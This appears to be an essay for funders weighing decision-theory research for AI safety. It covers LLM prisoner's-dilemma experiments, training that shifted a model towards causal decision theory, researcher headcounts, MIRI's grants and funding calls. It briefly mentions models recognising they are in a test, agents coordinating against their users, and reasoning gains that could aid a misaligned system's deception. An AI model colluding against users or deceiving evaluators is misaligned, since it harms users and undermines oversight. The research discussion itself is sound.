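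Kundu and colleagues describe the cooperators' reasoning with a number b, the probability that the other player will change its move if the agent changes its own. Suppose both players are cooperating, with the payoffs used earlier for games between programs. An agent that switches to defection gets 1 if the other player switches too and 5 if it doesn't:

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

When b is above one half, this is less than the 3 it gets from cooperating. At b = 0 the model reduces to ordinary game theory, in which each player holds the others' moves fixed. At b = 1 the players are exact copies and do best to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues' version of the game has the same threshold of one half, so the six AI models were, if anything, slightly cautious.

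However, a similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about how the other player will choose. In another experiment, the researchers told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources, including DTBench, a personality test and random coin tosses. The source made little difference to how often the models cooperated. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random sources as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues liken this to superstition, and point out that people are also more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

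The models also judged similarity generously. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, their answers agreed so rarely that similarity scores based on agreement led them to defect nearly every time. When each model instead read another's answers and explanations and scored the similarity itself, the scores were much higher and the models recovered about three-fifths of the possible gain from cooperating. Generous scoring helps when both models cooperate, but a model this easily persuaded could also be deceived by a fabricated score.

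### What multi-agent training does

Some researchers expected training to push models towards CDT. Before there were capable language models to test, Oesterheld's theoretical paper *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019) examined whether agents that try to earn a high score from an overseer behave according to their own decision theory or the overseer's.

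Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn high scores. In a later proposal on Manifund, a website for funding research, Oesterheld, Cooper and Chi Nguyen expected most RL with several agents to produce behaviour like that recommended by causal decision theory (CDT). They proposed training models to play the prisoner's dilemma against themselves, then checking whether the models' stated opinions on decision theory also changed.

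The LessWrong note describes an experiment of this kind on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The prompts described 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of Kimi reading the same text. In one, two stallholders at a fair had to decide whether to cut their prices. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

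For each prompt, Kimi produced 16 answers. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect:

- each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, and averages (7 − 8)/15 ≈ −0.07
- each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, and averages 16/15 ≈ 1.07

The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. The same happens with any other mixture, because defectors always score higher than cooperators in the same group. Yet each member of a group that always cooperates gets 1, while members of a group that always defects get nothing. Training compares each answer with others whose moves are already fixed, and a CDT agent compares its options in the same way.

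After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. When asked 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi never answered yes before training but did so 18 times afterwards.

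This shows that training on choices can change what a model says about decision theory in general, but not how much ordinary training does so. The researchers designed the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that developers will train models on such direct copies of the twin prisoner's dilemma. The pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more varied games, although developers may train models on far more of them. The researchers also think developers might easily undo the effect by training models for the decision theory they want.

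Kimi may not have learned CDT's reasoning either. One reader of the note, who prefers FDT, thought FDT should probably recommend defection in this setting too. On that view, training rewarded defection, and Kimi endorsed CDT partly because so much writing associates CDT with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas.

### Academic writing as training text

Academic literature may influence language models in ways its writers never intended, because the models learn from enormous amounts of text. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen pointed out that CDT is one of the leading theories in academic philosophy and that traditional game theory assumes it, so a developer could train a model towards CDT without thinking about decision theory. They also worried that this could be hard to reverse, because a CDT agent has reason to make its successors reason like CDT agents, and people who know little about the subject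 may take their opinions from the models they talk to.

Most specialists in decision theory favour two-boxing, but in measurements so far, the more capable models lean towards one-boxing. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll, found that all the major models one-boxed. It suggests that models may have learned this answer from people who write about decision theory online, such as members of LessWrong, or that one-boxing may be easier to reach by reasoning in words.

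Ideas from both academic philosophy and AI-safety research appear in models' reasoning. Even before training, Kimi sometimes defended CDT as the more standard view and dismissed LessWrong as a "hive mind". When Mythos 5 was given a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's termite letter that replaced the termites with a scandal, it named their paper, noted that they argue for refusing to pay, and gave that answer.

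But a model can cite a text that didn't shape its inclination. To measure the effect of academic writing, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it, and none of these studies did so. The claims that philosophy journals push models towards CDT and that LessWrong pushes them away from it are therefore still conjectures.

If either claim is true, it complicates the redundancy argument's third premise, that philosophers' results are available to AI developers. Published work could affect AI systems even if no developer reads it, and the literature's emphasis would reach the models along with its results. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen planned to influence models in this way by writing examples of good decision-theoretic reasoning for them to learn from.

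### Whether stated views predict conduct

A sceptic can reply that answers to famous puzzles are weak evidence of what a model will do when it has a task to complete. The Mythos 5 transcript supports this, since the model recognised the puzzle and wrote down what it took to be "the expected answer". Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have been influenced by recognising that it was in a test. One LessWrong reader found that Fable 5 took both boxes under an ordinary prompt, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

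Small changes in wording also affected the retrained Kimi. It usually called cooperation with a twin irrational, but in 20 attempts it never said that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma.

Some of the questions are also poor measures of attitude. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no every time, which counts as favouring CDT, but someone who favours EDT could easily give the same answer. As Cooper noted, such questions make a model look less favourable to EDT than it is.

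However, some evidence links models' opinions about decision theory to their choices. In the similarity study, models' choices mostly fitted the reasoning they wrote down. Kimi K2.6 offers the closest comparison because researchers tested both its opinions and its choices. Before retraining, the alternatives to CDT that it named were mostly theories like FDT and UDT, and it cooperated when told that the other player was 100% similar. When training changed its choices, its stated opinions moved in the same direction, so the two are connected in at least one model. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen had also proposed the reverse test, in which researchers change a model's stated opinions and see whether its choices follow.

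Even a model that sincerely favoured EDT might not cooperate in general. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in public goods games, where each player can pay into a fund that benefits everyone equally. Models designed to reason at length cooperated less than others. This doesn't contradict the DTBench results, because an EDT agent that sees no link between its choice and the other players' has the same reason to keep its money as a CDT agent.

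## Whether the area is neglected: counting people and discounting overlap

How neglected a problem is depends on how much useful work people already do on it, including work done for other purposes. A funder who counts only safety researchers ignores philosophers' contributions, while one who counts every academic decision theorist gives a paper on Pascal's wager as much weight as a paper on functional decision theory (FDT). A funder needs to estimate how much academic work bears on the questions that matter for safety, and how useful that work is compared with research aimed at those questions.

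### Leech's model

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, attempted both estimates for AI safety as a whole in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). People who prioritised AI safety often cited how few others worked on it. In 2017, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the number below 100. Leech thought such figures were misleading because they left out academics who help with safety while working on something else. A researcher who stops an AI system from failing on noisy data may only want a better product, but the result could also help make more advanced systems safe.

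Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000. To find the relevant share of their work, he combined four percentages:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make existing systems safer. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with the safety of existing systems. SL is the share of safety research on existing systems that would also help control far more advanced ones.

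Suppose, for illustration, that C is 80%, S is 5%, CS is 10% and SL is 20%. The relevant share is then 2.6%, or 2,340 people in a field of 90,000. Leech counted each unit of such work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, so these academics would count as 468 dedicated researchers.

Leech meant this as a cautious estimate. It left out companies, every subject except computer science, and advantages of universities such as experienced supervisors and government money. He concluded that academics contribute at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as people who work on safety for its own sake. He had little confidence in his numbers, and after reading the replies he wrote that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound. He still considered AI safety highly neglected relative to its importance.

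The model did not include decision theory. Leech mentioned it only as a subject that could be just as relevant as the technical fields he had counted.

### Replies to the model

In the first reply, Buck Shlegeris gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger. He thought that AI alignment probably requires focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. He estimated that the safety community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

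Academics would then have done 30% of the work, or three-sevenths as much as the safety community. One review of safety papers from 2019 covered about 110 researchers. If they were the whole community, the academics' contribution would equal that of 47 dedicated researchers. Divided among the 2,340 people in the illustration, that makes each person equal to 2% of a dedicated researcher, so the discount would be 98% instead of 80%.

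Shlegeris also found a tension in Leech's examples. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, then said that two pieces of work by the safety community in 2019 alone seemed more significant than any of them. Leech answered that the nine were just the ones he had come across. He agreed that weighting work by its value would be better than counting people, which he had done because it was easier.

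The next reply compared AI safety to animal welfare. Many academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on which animals are conscious or how farms should treat them. It would still be strange to conclude from the size of zoology that animal welfare is not neglected.

The comparison is a good argument against judging whether a problem is neglected by the size of the nearest academic subject. It is weaker against Leech, who tried to count only the relevant part of the subject, and it fits some of decision theory badly. Gauthier and Spohn were trying to answer nearly the same question as Yudkowsky and Soares, whereas a zoologist who studies bird migration is not trying to answer a question about welfare.

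Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that most problems get some help from neighbouring fields. Counting this help weakens the case for AI safety relative to other causes only if AI safety gets more of it than they do. Likewise, within AI safety, a funder who discounts decision theory because philosophers study it should also discount research on how neural networks reach their answers, which Leech called "a huge academic fad".

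Another reader asked how much an author's purpose matters, giving the example of someone who studies embedded agency without ever having heard that AI could threaten humanity. The reader thought this might make the work only 10% less useful, but would not have been very surprised if it made the work 98% less useful.

### How many people there are

Nobody seems to have published a count of working academic decision theorists, and lists of papers are a poor substitute. In 2025, PhilArchive's *Decision Theory* page had 4,423 entries. PhilSci Archive, which collects preprints in the philosophy of science, had 366 on decision theory in March 2026. Most of this literature covers subjects such as attitudes to risk, moral uncertainty and the role of emotions in choice, and has little to do with predictors or copies.

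The PhilPapers category *Newcomb's Problem* is much smaller, with 131 entries. Only 41 of them date from 2014 to 2024, fewer than four a year. Five philosophers (Arif Ahmed, Dmitri Gallow, Preston Greene, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells) wrote or edited 21 of the first 50 entries, which go back to 2013. The category has no editor, and it omits the papers by Levinstein and Soares, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, and by MacAskill and colleagues, which are three of the best-known papers that connect the two fields.

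The 2020 PhilPapers survey gives a rough idea of how many philosophers specialise in decision theory. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 23% completed it. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 48 specialists in decision theory answered the question about Newcomb's problem. If specialists responded at the same rate as everyone else, about 207 were invited. The same calculation gives about 80 in the leading departments, where 22 specialists answered and the response rate was 27%.

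The true figure may be lower if decision theorists were unusually keen to take part. But the organisers mostly invited established members of philosophy departments, so 207 leaves out many doctoral students and junior researchers, as well as economists and computer scientists. Three hundred is a reasonable round number for the whole group. Including other philosophers would make no sense, since PhilPeople's *Survey Results* records that 714 of the 1,785 who completed the survey skipped the Newcomb question or did not know enough about it to answer.

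For the safety community, the best available count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated that 604 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, at 67 active organisations. Three of these organisations specialise in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents:

| Organisation | Founded | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 2017 | 2 |
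| Dovetail Research | 2022 | 5 |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | 1 |

That makes eight people, or 1.3% of the technical staff. McAleese also lists ten people at MIRI but marks its technical research as closed in 2024. Of the 30 technical organisations in the list that started in 2023 or later, only Orthogonal, which has one researcher, works on agent foundations.

These eight do not all study decision theory, and some people who do are listed elsewhere or not at all. McAleese put Vincent Conitzer's group of eight under "multi-agent alignment" and five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk in a separate list of non-technical organisations. He lists two researchers who work alone, neither under agent foundations, and may have missed others. For each organisation, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess". One reader noticed that his estimates for earlier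 years had grown since his previous survey, and suggested that the new total might be too low by a third or more. The number of people working full-time on decision theory for AI safety could therefore be anywhere from a few to about twenty.

### Applying the model to decision theory

The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose there are 300 academic decision theorists, 10% of their work overlaps with what safety researchers need, and each unit of overlapping work is 80% less effective than dedicated work. Then:

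300 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 6 effective researchers

Suppose also that five people already work on decision theory for the sake of AI safety, and that the value of adding another researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working. A funder who counts only those five will value the next researcher at one-fifth of some fixed amount. Including the academics brings the total to 11, so the next researcher is worth one-eleventh of that amount, or about 45% of the funder's estimate.

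The next table keeps the 300 academics and five safety researchers but varies the other two numbers. Each entry gives the value of adding one more researcher, as a percentage of the value we would estimate by counting only safety researchers.

| Academic work that overlaps | 50% discount | 80% discount | 98% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 81% | 98% |
| 10% | 25% | 45% | 89% |
| 30% | 10% | 22% | 74% |

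The headcounts matter less than either percentage. The 45% rises to 56% with 200 academics instead of 300, or to 63% with ten safety researchers instead of five.

### Which values are defensible

The first 50 entries on PhilArchive's list give a rough check on the overlap. Three are about AI. In one, Gallow examines the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as their own survival. The other two concern Elliott Thornley's proposal to train AI systems that have no preference about how long they run before someone shuts them down. Five more entries discuss subjects that safety researchers also care about, including logical omniscience, causal and evidential reasoning, and theories that defeat their own aims. The overlap is 6% if only the AI entries count and 16% if all eight do. These entries are not a random sample, but an estimate of 10% looks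 reasonable and 30% is hard to defend.

At an 80% discount, raising the overlap from 6% to 16% lowers the next researcher's value from 58% to 34% of the original figure. The discount is much less certain than the overlap. If the overlap is 10%, a discount of 10% gives a value of 16%, while a discount of 98% gives 89%. So whether the area is neglected depends mainly on how useful academic work is when it was not written with AI in mind.

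Some of that work has been very useful, and a discount of 98% is too severe for theories as close to UDT and FDT as Meacham's and Spohn's. One of Leech's readers expected progress on philosophical questions to come mostly by luck, from academics who are free to follow their interests and happen to know the right things. But safety researchers have often had to adapt philosophers' results before using them, as with Spohn's common cause, so a discount near zero is also implausible. For the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, a discount between 50% and 80% seems fair.

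The calculation has two weaknesses that better estimates would not fix. The first is that it depends on how a funder classifies people. Leech avoided counting anyone twice by treating university research motivated by safety, perhaps a third of all safety research, as part of the safety community. Suppose three of the 30 relevant academics turn out to be working on decision theory because of AI. Reclassifying them as part of the safety community would raise the total effort from 11 to 13.4, although nobody would be doing any more work. Levinstein and Conitzer, for example, could easily be counted in either group, since both hold university posts and have written papers with safety researchers.

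The second weakness is that it counts only people working now. If earlier research has found the easier results, past effort should lower the value of the next researcher too. Assuming neither group changed size, six effective academics a year since 1969 would have put in about 342 years of work by 2026, and five safety researchers a year since 2009 about 85. On those figures, the next researcher is worth about a fifth of what a count of safety work alone suggests.

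Both versions treat decision theory as a single problem, though philosophers have written far more about some parts of it than others. Another reader of Leech's post made a related point about AI safety. If two kinds of research can replace each other, neglecting one does no harm, but if a solution requires both, plentiful work on one can't make up for a lack of the other. FDT is an example of the second case, because it needs an account of what would follow if an algorithm had a different output, no matter how many papers philosophers write about Newcomb's problem.

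The same totals can be divided between two questions. One is whether an agent should reason causally or evidentially, which philosophers have debated for decades. The other is how an agent that knows its own source code should think about options it will not take, which only a few philosophers, such as Kocurek and Schwarz, have discussed. The division below is again only illustrative.

| | Causal or evidential reasoning | Agents that know their own code |
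|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 1 | 4 |
| Academics whose work is relevant | 27 | 3 |
| What those academics are worth at an 80% discount | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Total effort | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Next researcher's value, compared with a count of safety staff alone | 16% | 87% |

If we count only safety staff, the debate between causal and evidential decision theory looks four times as neglected as the study of agents that can read their own code. If we also count academics, the study of these agents is more neglected, and a lower discount for the causal and evidential debate would widen the gap. Philosophers' work is therefore a good reason not to hire another safety researcher to argue about Newcomb's problem, but a weak reason not to hire one to study agents that can read their own code.

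## What safety grants for decision theory have bought, and what more money might change

AI-safety funders have paid for research on decision theory since before 2016, and Open Philanthropy, one of the largest, has published its opinion of some of the results. A funder can use this record, along with illustrative figures, to judge the value of adding another researcher.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

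In 2016, while considering a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy found the institute's research especially hard to evaluate. Open Philanthropy asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent four papers and one unpublished result. The selection favoured newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part in Open Philanthropy's review as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each paper in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

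Four of the five items concerned logical uncertainty, and the other concerned reflection, a system's reasoning about computations like its own. None was about Newcomb's problem, UDT or FDT. The FairBot paper was too old to qualify, and Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid work that Christiano had co-written.

Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had built a form of self-reference into HOL, a theorem-proving program. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this. Open Philanthropy compared all the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have been much more productive. At its 2015 rate, MIRI spent about $2.5 million in 18 months, although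 these five items were only part of what it funded with that money.

The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. This judgement covers decision theory, which was part of the agenda. It looks worse for MIRI now than in 2016, because deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems.

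Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. Full funding would have been about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its assessment, partly because few people were qualified to make one, and Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted to credit MIRI for describing the problem of aligning an AI system's values early and in detail, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Another reason, directly relevant to redundancy, was that support would be especially valuable if the research was better than it looked, because traditional funders were unlikely to provide it.

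### Soares's reply and a larger grant

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed in a MIRI post (2016) that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable. But he pointed out that two of the papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction, the unpublished result. Open Philanthropy had heard a presentation of that result, but no outside reviewer had seen it.

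Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, explained how the two papers were connected. One gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of pi comes to consider a remote digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. He agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. But the simplest methods for the two tasks surprisingly seemed incompatible, and attempts to reconcile them produced logical induction. A reviewer who read the papers separately could easily have missed this.

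Soares and the advisers also disagreed about reflection. Suppose an AI system will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. Standard results in logic prevent it from proving this about a successor that uses the same proof system. One adviser suggested adding assumptions that would let the system trust a fixed number of generations of successors, and expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb anyway. Soares replied that the added assumptions would leave the underlying problem unsolved, and that rules of thumb will probably fail too if the ideal method they approximate doesn't work.

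He traced most of the disagreement to two other questions. He thought it would be harder than the advisers expected to align a very capable AI system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also gave basic research a better chance than they did of changing which kind of advanced AI came first. His view on that second question now looks mistaken, since the leading developers did not adopt any design from this research.

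In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It said the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several other large grants in the field.

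A philosopher of science objected that Open Philanthropy had explained the smaller grant at length but had justified a grant more than seven times as large with an anonymous reviewer's opinion. When she asked for the reasoning, it said it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or arguments. She recommended an open call for projects, a panel of experts, and further money only after researchers had met agreed goals. One defender answered that Open Philanthropy deliberately trusts individual judgement because funders who must justify every grant in writing tend to avoid unusual ideas. The defender added that no established group of experts on long-term AI risk existed.

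That may be a good reason for making the grant, but other funders can learn little from it because they can't tell whether the reviewer valued logical induction as mathematics or as a contribution to safety.

It is also hard to say what the money bought. Both grants were for general support, and in 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy line of research. Soares said in December 2020 that this research had largely failed. A good part of the larger grant therefore probably paid for something other than decision theory or logical uncertainty.

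### The end of MIRI's team

MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023. In June 2024 it announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. AI had advanced so quickly that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of research to produce significant results in time. MIRI considered, but decided against, giving the team a new focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella.

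One reader thought it odd for MIRI to give up some of its research while calling for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, since the point of a halt would be to gain time for research, and the research MIRI was giving up might need that time. A member of MIRI's staff replied that the institute still paid for some alignment research but that its leaders did not have enough hope for agent foundations in particular. In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for more than a month and had not yet found a grant.

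The team's original sponsors concluded that it was unlikely to succeed in time, which is evidence against the value of funding it. But no university or other funder immediately took over the salary of one of its best-known members, which suggests that the work is neglected.

### The acausal safety team

Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen set out instead to study how AI models reason about decisions and how training might change this. They were especially interested in acausal interactions, in which agents who have no contact take account of how each other will reason. In their funding request on Manifund, they wrote that as far as they knew nobody else was working on the problem "even close to full-time".

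They thought the stakes were high because an AI system that handled these interactions badly could be exploited and lose the resources people had entrusted to it, or miss out on gains from cooperating with agents elsewhere in the universe. They expected better decision-making to bring some benefit even in an AI system with bad values, because the system might treat other civilisations better, and some of those might share human values. Much of this depends on agents nobody has observed. But they also expected better decision-making to help with ordinary cooperation. For example, a language model could check whether its advice would still be good if every copy of it gave that advice to every user.

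According to Nguyen's account on the site, five donations raised $80,050 towards Cooper's salary and research costs. One donor, Thomas Larsen, had heard only praise for the team but thought it fairly likely that they would make no progress, and he was unsure whether progress would help or do harm. He also noted that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, did not fund work of this type. Open Philanthropy could recommend it to other donors, but much less money was available from them.

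Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen all now work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, and their main project has changed. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes three tests, developed with Anthropic, of how well models reason about questions that neither experiment nor proof can settle. *DTBench*, their set of questions about decision theory, supplies one of the three. Oesterheld still takes "a keen interest" in acausal interactions, according to *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, MATS's page for applicants to its research training programme. But he expects only a small minority of applicants to have the right skills for projects on how AI systems reason about them.

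The team's work therefore attracted support once it became useful for other kinds of safety research. This probably leaves even less effort for the problem nobody else was studying.

### The $10 million call

Far more money is available for research on the safety of AI systems that interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call for proposals offering up to $10 million in total, about 125 times what the acausal safety team raised on Manifund. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, applicants had until 8 August to request up to $1 million for one or two years, with decisions expected in the autumn.

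The funders know the decision theory literature. They cite Conitzer and Oesterheld, and in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences refers to Tennenholtz's paper on program equilibrium when it asks for ways agents could make binding commitments by delegating to programs that others can check. But the funders want research on large groups of realistic agents that different people or companies have deployed. They exclude purely philosophical work and simple games, unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to such groups.

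| Research | Eligible? |
|---|---|
| Commitments between AI agents that can inspect each other's code | Yes, if tested with advanced models in realistic conditions |
| Detecting agents that coordinate against their users | Yes, if several parties deploy the agents |
| Two models playing a prisoner's dilemma, as in Kundu and colleagues' study | Not without an extension to larger, more realistic groups |
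| Retraining one model to reason differently about its copies | Not if researchers test only that model or pairs of models |
| Defining what would follow if an algorithm had a different output | No |

The call covers practical uses of program equilibrium but leaves out the two parts of decision theory with the strongest claim to be neglected: the account of supposition that FDT lacks, and experiments on how training affects a model's decision theory. A funder who saw only the call's title might conclude that others were already paying for decision theory.

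### Would academics have produced the results anyway?

Academic philosophers would almost certainly have produced some of these results without AI-safety research. Meacham wrote down a rule much like UDT a few months before Dai posted his, and three academics separately reached the idea behind MIRROR between 1984 and 2004. Oesterheld and Conitzer's bet probably appeared at most a few years earlier than it otherwise would have, since Ahmed and Gallow were devising similar cases at about the same time.

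Other results are harder to judge because no academic had come as close. One crude method is to ask how long the problem or its main ingredients had been available. Suppose academics went T years without finding a result and safety researchers then found it. If that moment was equally likely to fall anywhere in the whole period academics would have needed, the chance that they would have found the result within the next t years is

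t / (T + t)

Reflective oracles gave an answer to a problem about agents who learn to predict each other, which the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had raised in 1993. The problem was 22 years old when MIRI's researchers described the oracles in 2015, so the chance of an academic solution within ten more years was 10/32, or about 31%.

| Result | Starting point | Years until safety researchers found it | Chance of an academic discovery within ten more years |
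|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by proof | Programs that read each other, 1984 | 29 | 26% |
| Reflective oracles | Kalai and Lehrer's problem, 1993 | 22 | 31% |
| Logical induction | Savage's request, 1967 | 49 | 17% |
| The ε program | Howard's endless loop, 1988 | 30 | 25% |

These figures are probably too low. The formula ignores the growth of academic interest in AI, and few people were trying to solve some of these problems during the years it counts. The ε program is so simple that 25% seems especially low. Logical induction also drew on recent ideas about computational limits, so it would be unfair to count every year since 1967. Counting from 2004, when Gaifman published his paper on reasoning with limited resources, raises the chance to 45%.

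Even so, academics might well have taken more than a decade to find some of these results. Soares gave a plausible reason in his comments on the reviews. He said that MIRI looked for easy discoveries where established fields had little reason to look, and that such questions are "often an awkward fit for academia". A logician gains little by applying Löb's theorem to the prisoner's dilemma, and a game theorist may never have heard of the theorem.

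FDT falls somewhere between these cases. Spohn had already drawn a similar diagram, and academics would probably have gone on refining it, but they had less reason to replace the mental state in it with a mathematical function. Safety researchers probably brought the results of testing AI models forward by only a year or two, since any laboratory could have written questions like DTBench's once capable models existed.

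Getting a result early is valuable only if someone uses it before it would have been found anyway. Ten years after MIRI published logical induction, other researchers have built on it, but no developer is known to use it to make an AI system safer. The grants seem to have produced knowledge sooner without yet affecting safety.

### Whether AI will soon do the work

The formal parts of this research may now be worth postponing. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) also describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. Its three human authors credited an AI model with the main ideas and said their own part was to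 check, simplify and clarify them.

Much of the remaining mathematics in decision theory looks within reach of AI systems once someone has stated it precisely. Two examples are the new version of Joyce's theorem that FDT needs and better guarantees about how soon logical induction's probabilities become reasonable. AI systems might solve either problem in a few days. A three-year grant to work on one of them would buy nothing if the researcher finished in 2030 and an AI system could have done the same work in 2028. A small grant to state such problems clearly and check the answers might be worth more.

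However, stating the problem is often the hard part. The theorems about logical induction depended on first finding the right definition, and functional decision theory still lacks a definition of what would be different if an algorithm had another output. An AI system could propose a hundred definitions and prove theorems about each, but people would still have to decide which one captures what they meant, and proof checkers can't help with that decision.

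In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The Conceptual Reasoning Index is meant to measure progress on open-ended tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to guessing, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. In August 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

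The largest part of the index tests whether models judge arguments as experts do. It uses 1,461 objections to short texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and Cooper rated nearly all of the objections. Overall scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to approach the ceiling on the argument-judging part in about a year. Models are already near the ceiling on DTBench's capability questions, where Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right.

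This suggests that models may soon help with open-ended questions too. But the index measures how well models judge arguments that people have selected, and does not yet measure how well they produce new ones. A model can know what each decision theory recommends in 407 multiple-choice questions and still be unable to invent a better theory.

Cooper and his colleagues hope that improving this kind of reasoning will let AI systems contribute earlier to AI-safety research. WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* objects that better reasoning could help a misaligned system as much as it helps safety researchers. It proposes checking, for example, whether models that become more consistent in their probabilities also become better at deception. The objection has some force here, because a model might reason well about decision theory for purposes its developers would not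 approve of.

### The argument that waiting could lock in a decision theory

The acausal safety team argued on Manifund that people can't safely leave all of this to later AI systems, because those systems may already be committed to a decision theory. A CDT agent that can choose how its successors reason will produce something like Son of CDT, and more intelligence would not necessarily change this. Agents with other theories would also favour their own, so whichever theory comes first may have a lasting advantage.

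The second route is through people who take their opinions from the models they talk to. If early models favour one theory, their users may train later models to favour it too. This could happen without the models or the users identifying the subject as decision theory.

The team also worried that AI systems might become good at persuasion and prediction, and so enter into important dealings with one another, while they were still poor at reasoning about such dealings. Some companies might train models towards CDT on purpose, to make copies of a model less likely to coordinate. The team thought this could be reasonable if limited to particular models, but did not expect companies to take the necessary care by default.

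Later evidence has weakened part of this case. The more capable models lean towards EDT, and developers might easily undo the kind of training that moved Kimi towards CDT, though only if they notice the shift.

The strength of the lock-in is also unclear. Today, people decide how new models are trained, and they can retrain a model that reasons badly. The argument becomes much stronger if AI systems take over most AI research, as they are beginning to do, because they would then influence how the next models reason. A funder who expects this within a few years has a reason to act before AI systems can do the philosophical work themselves.

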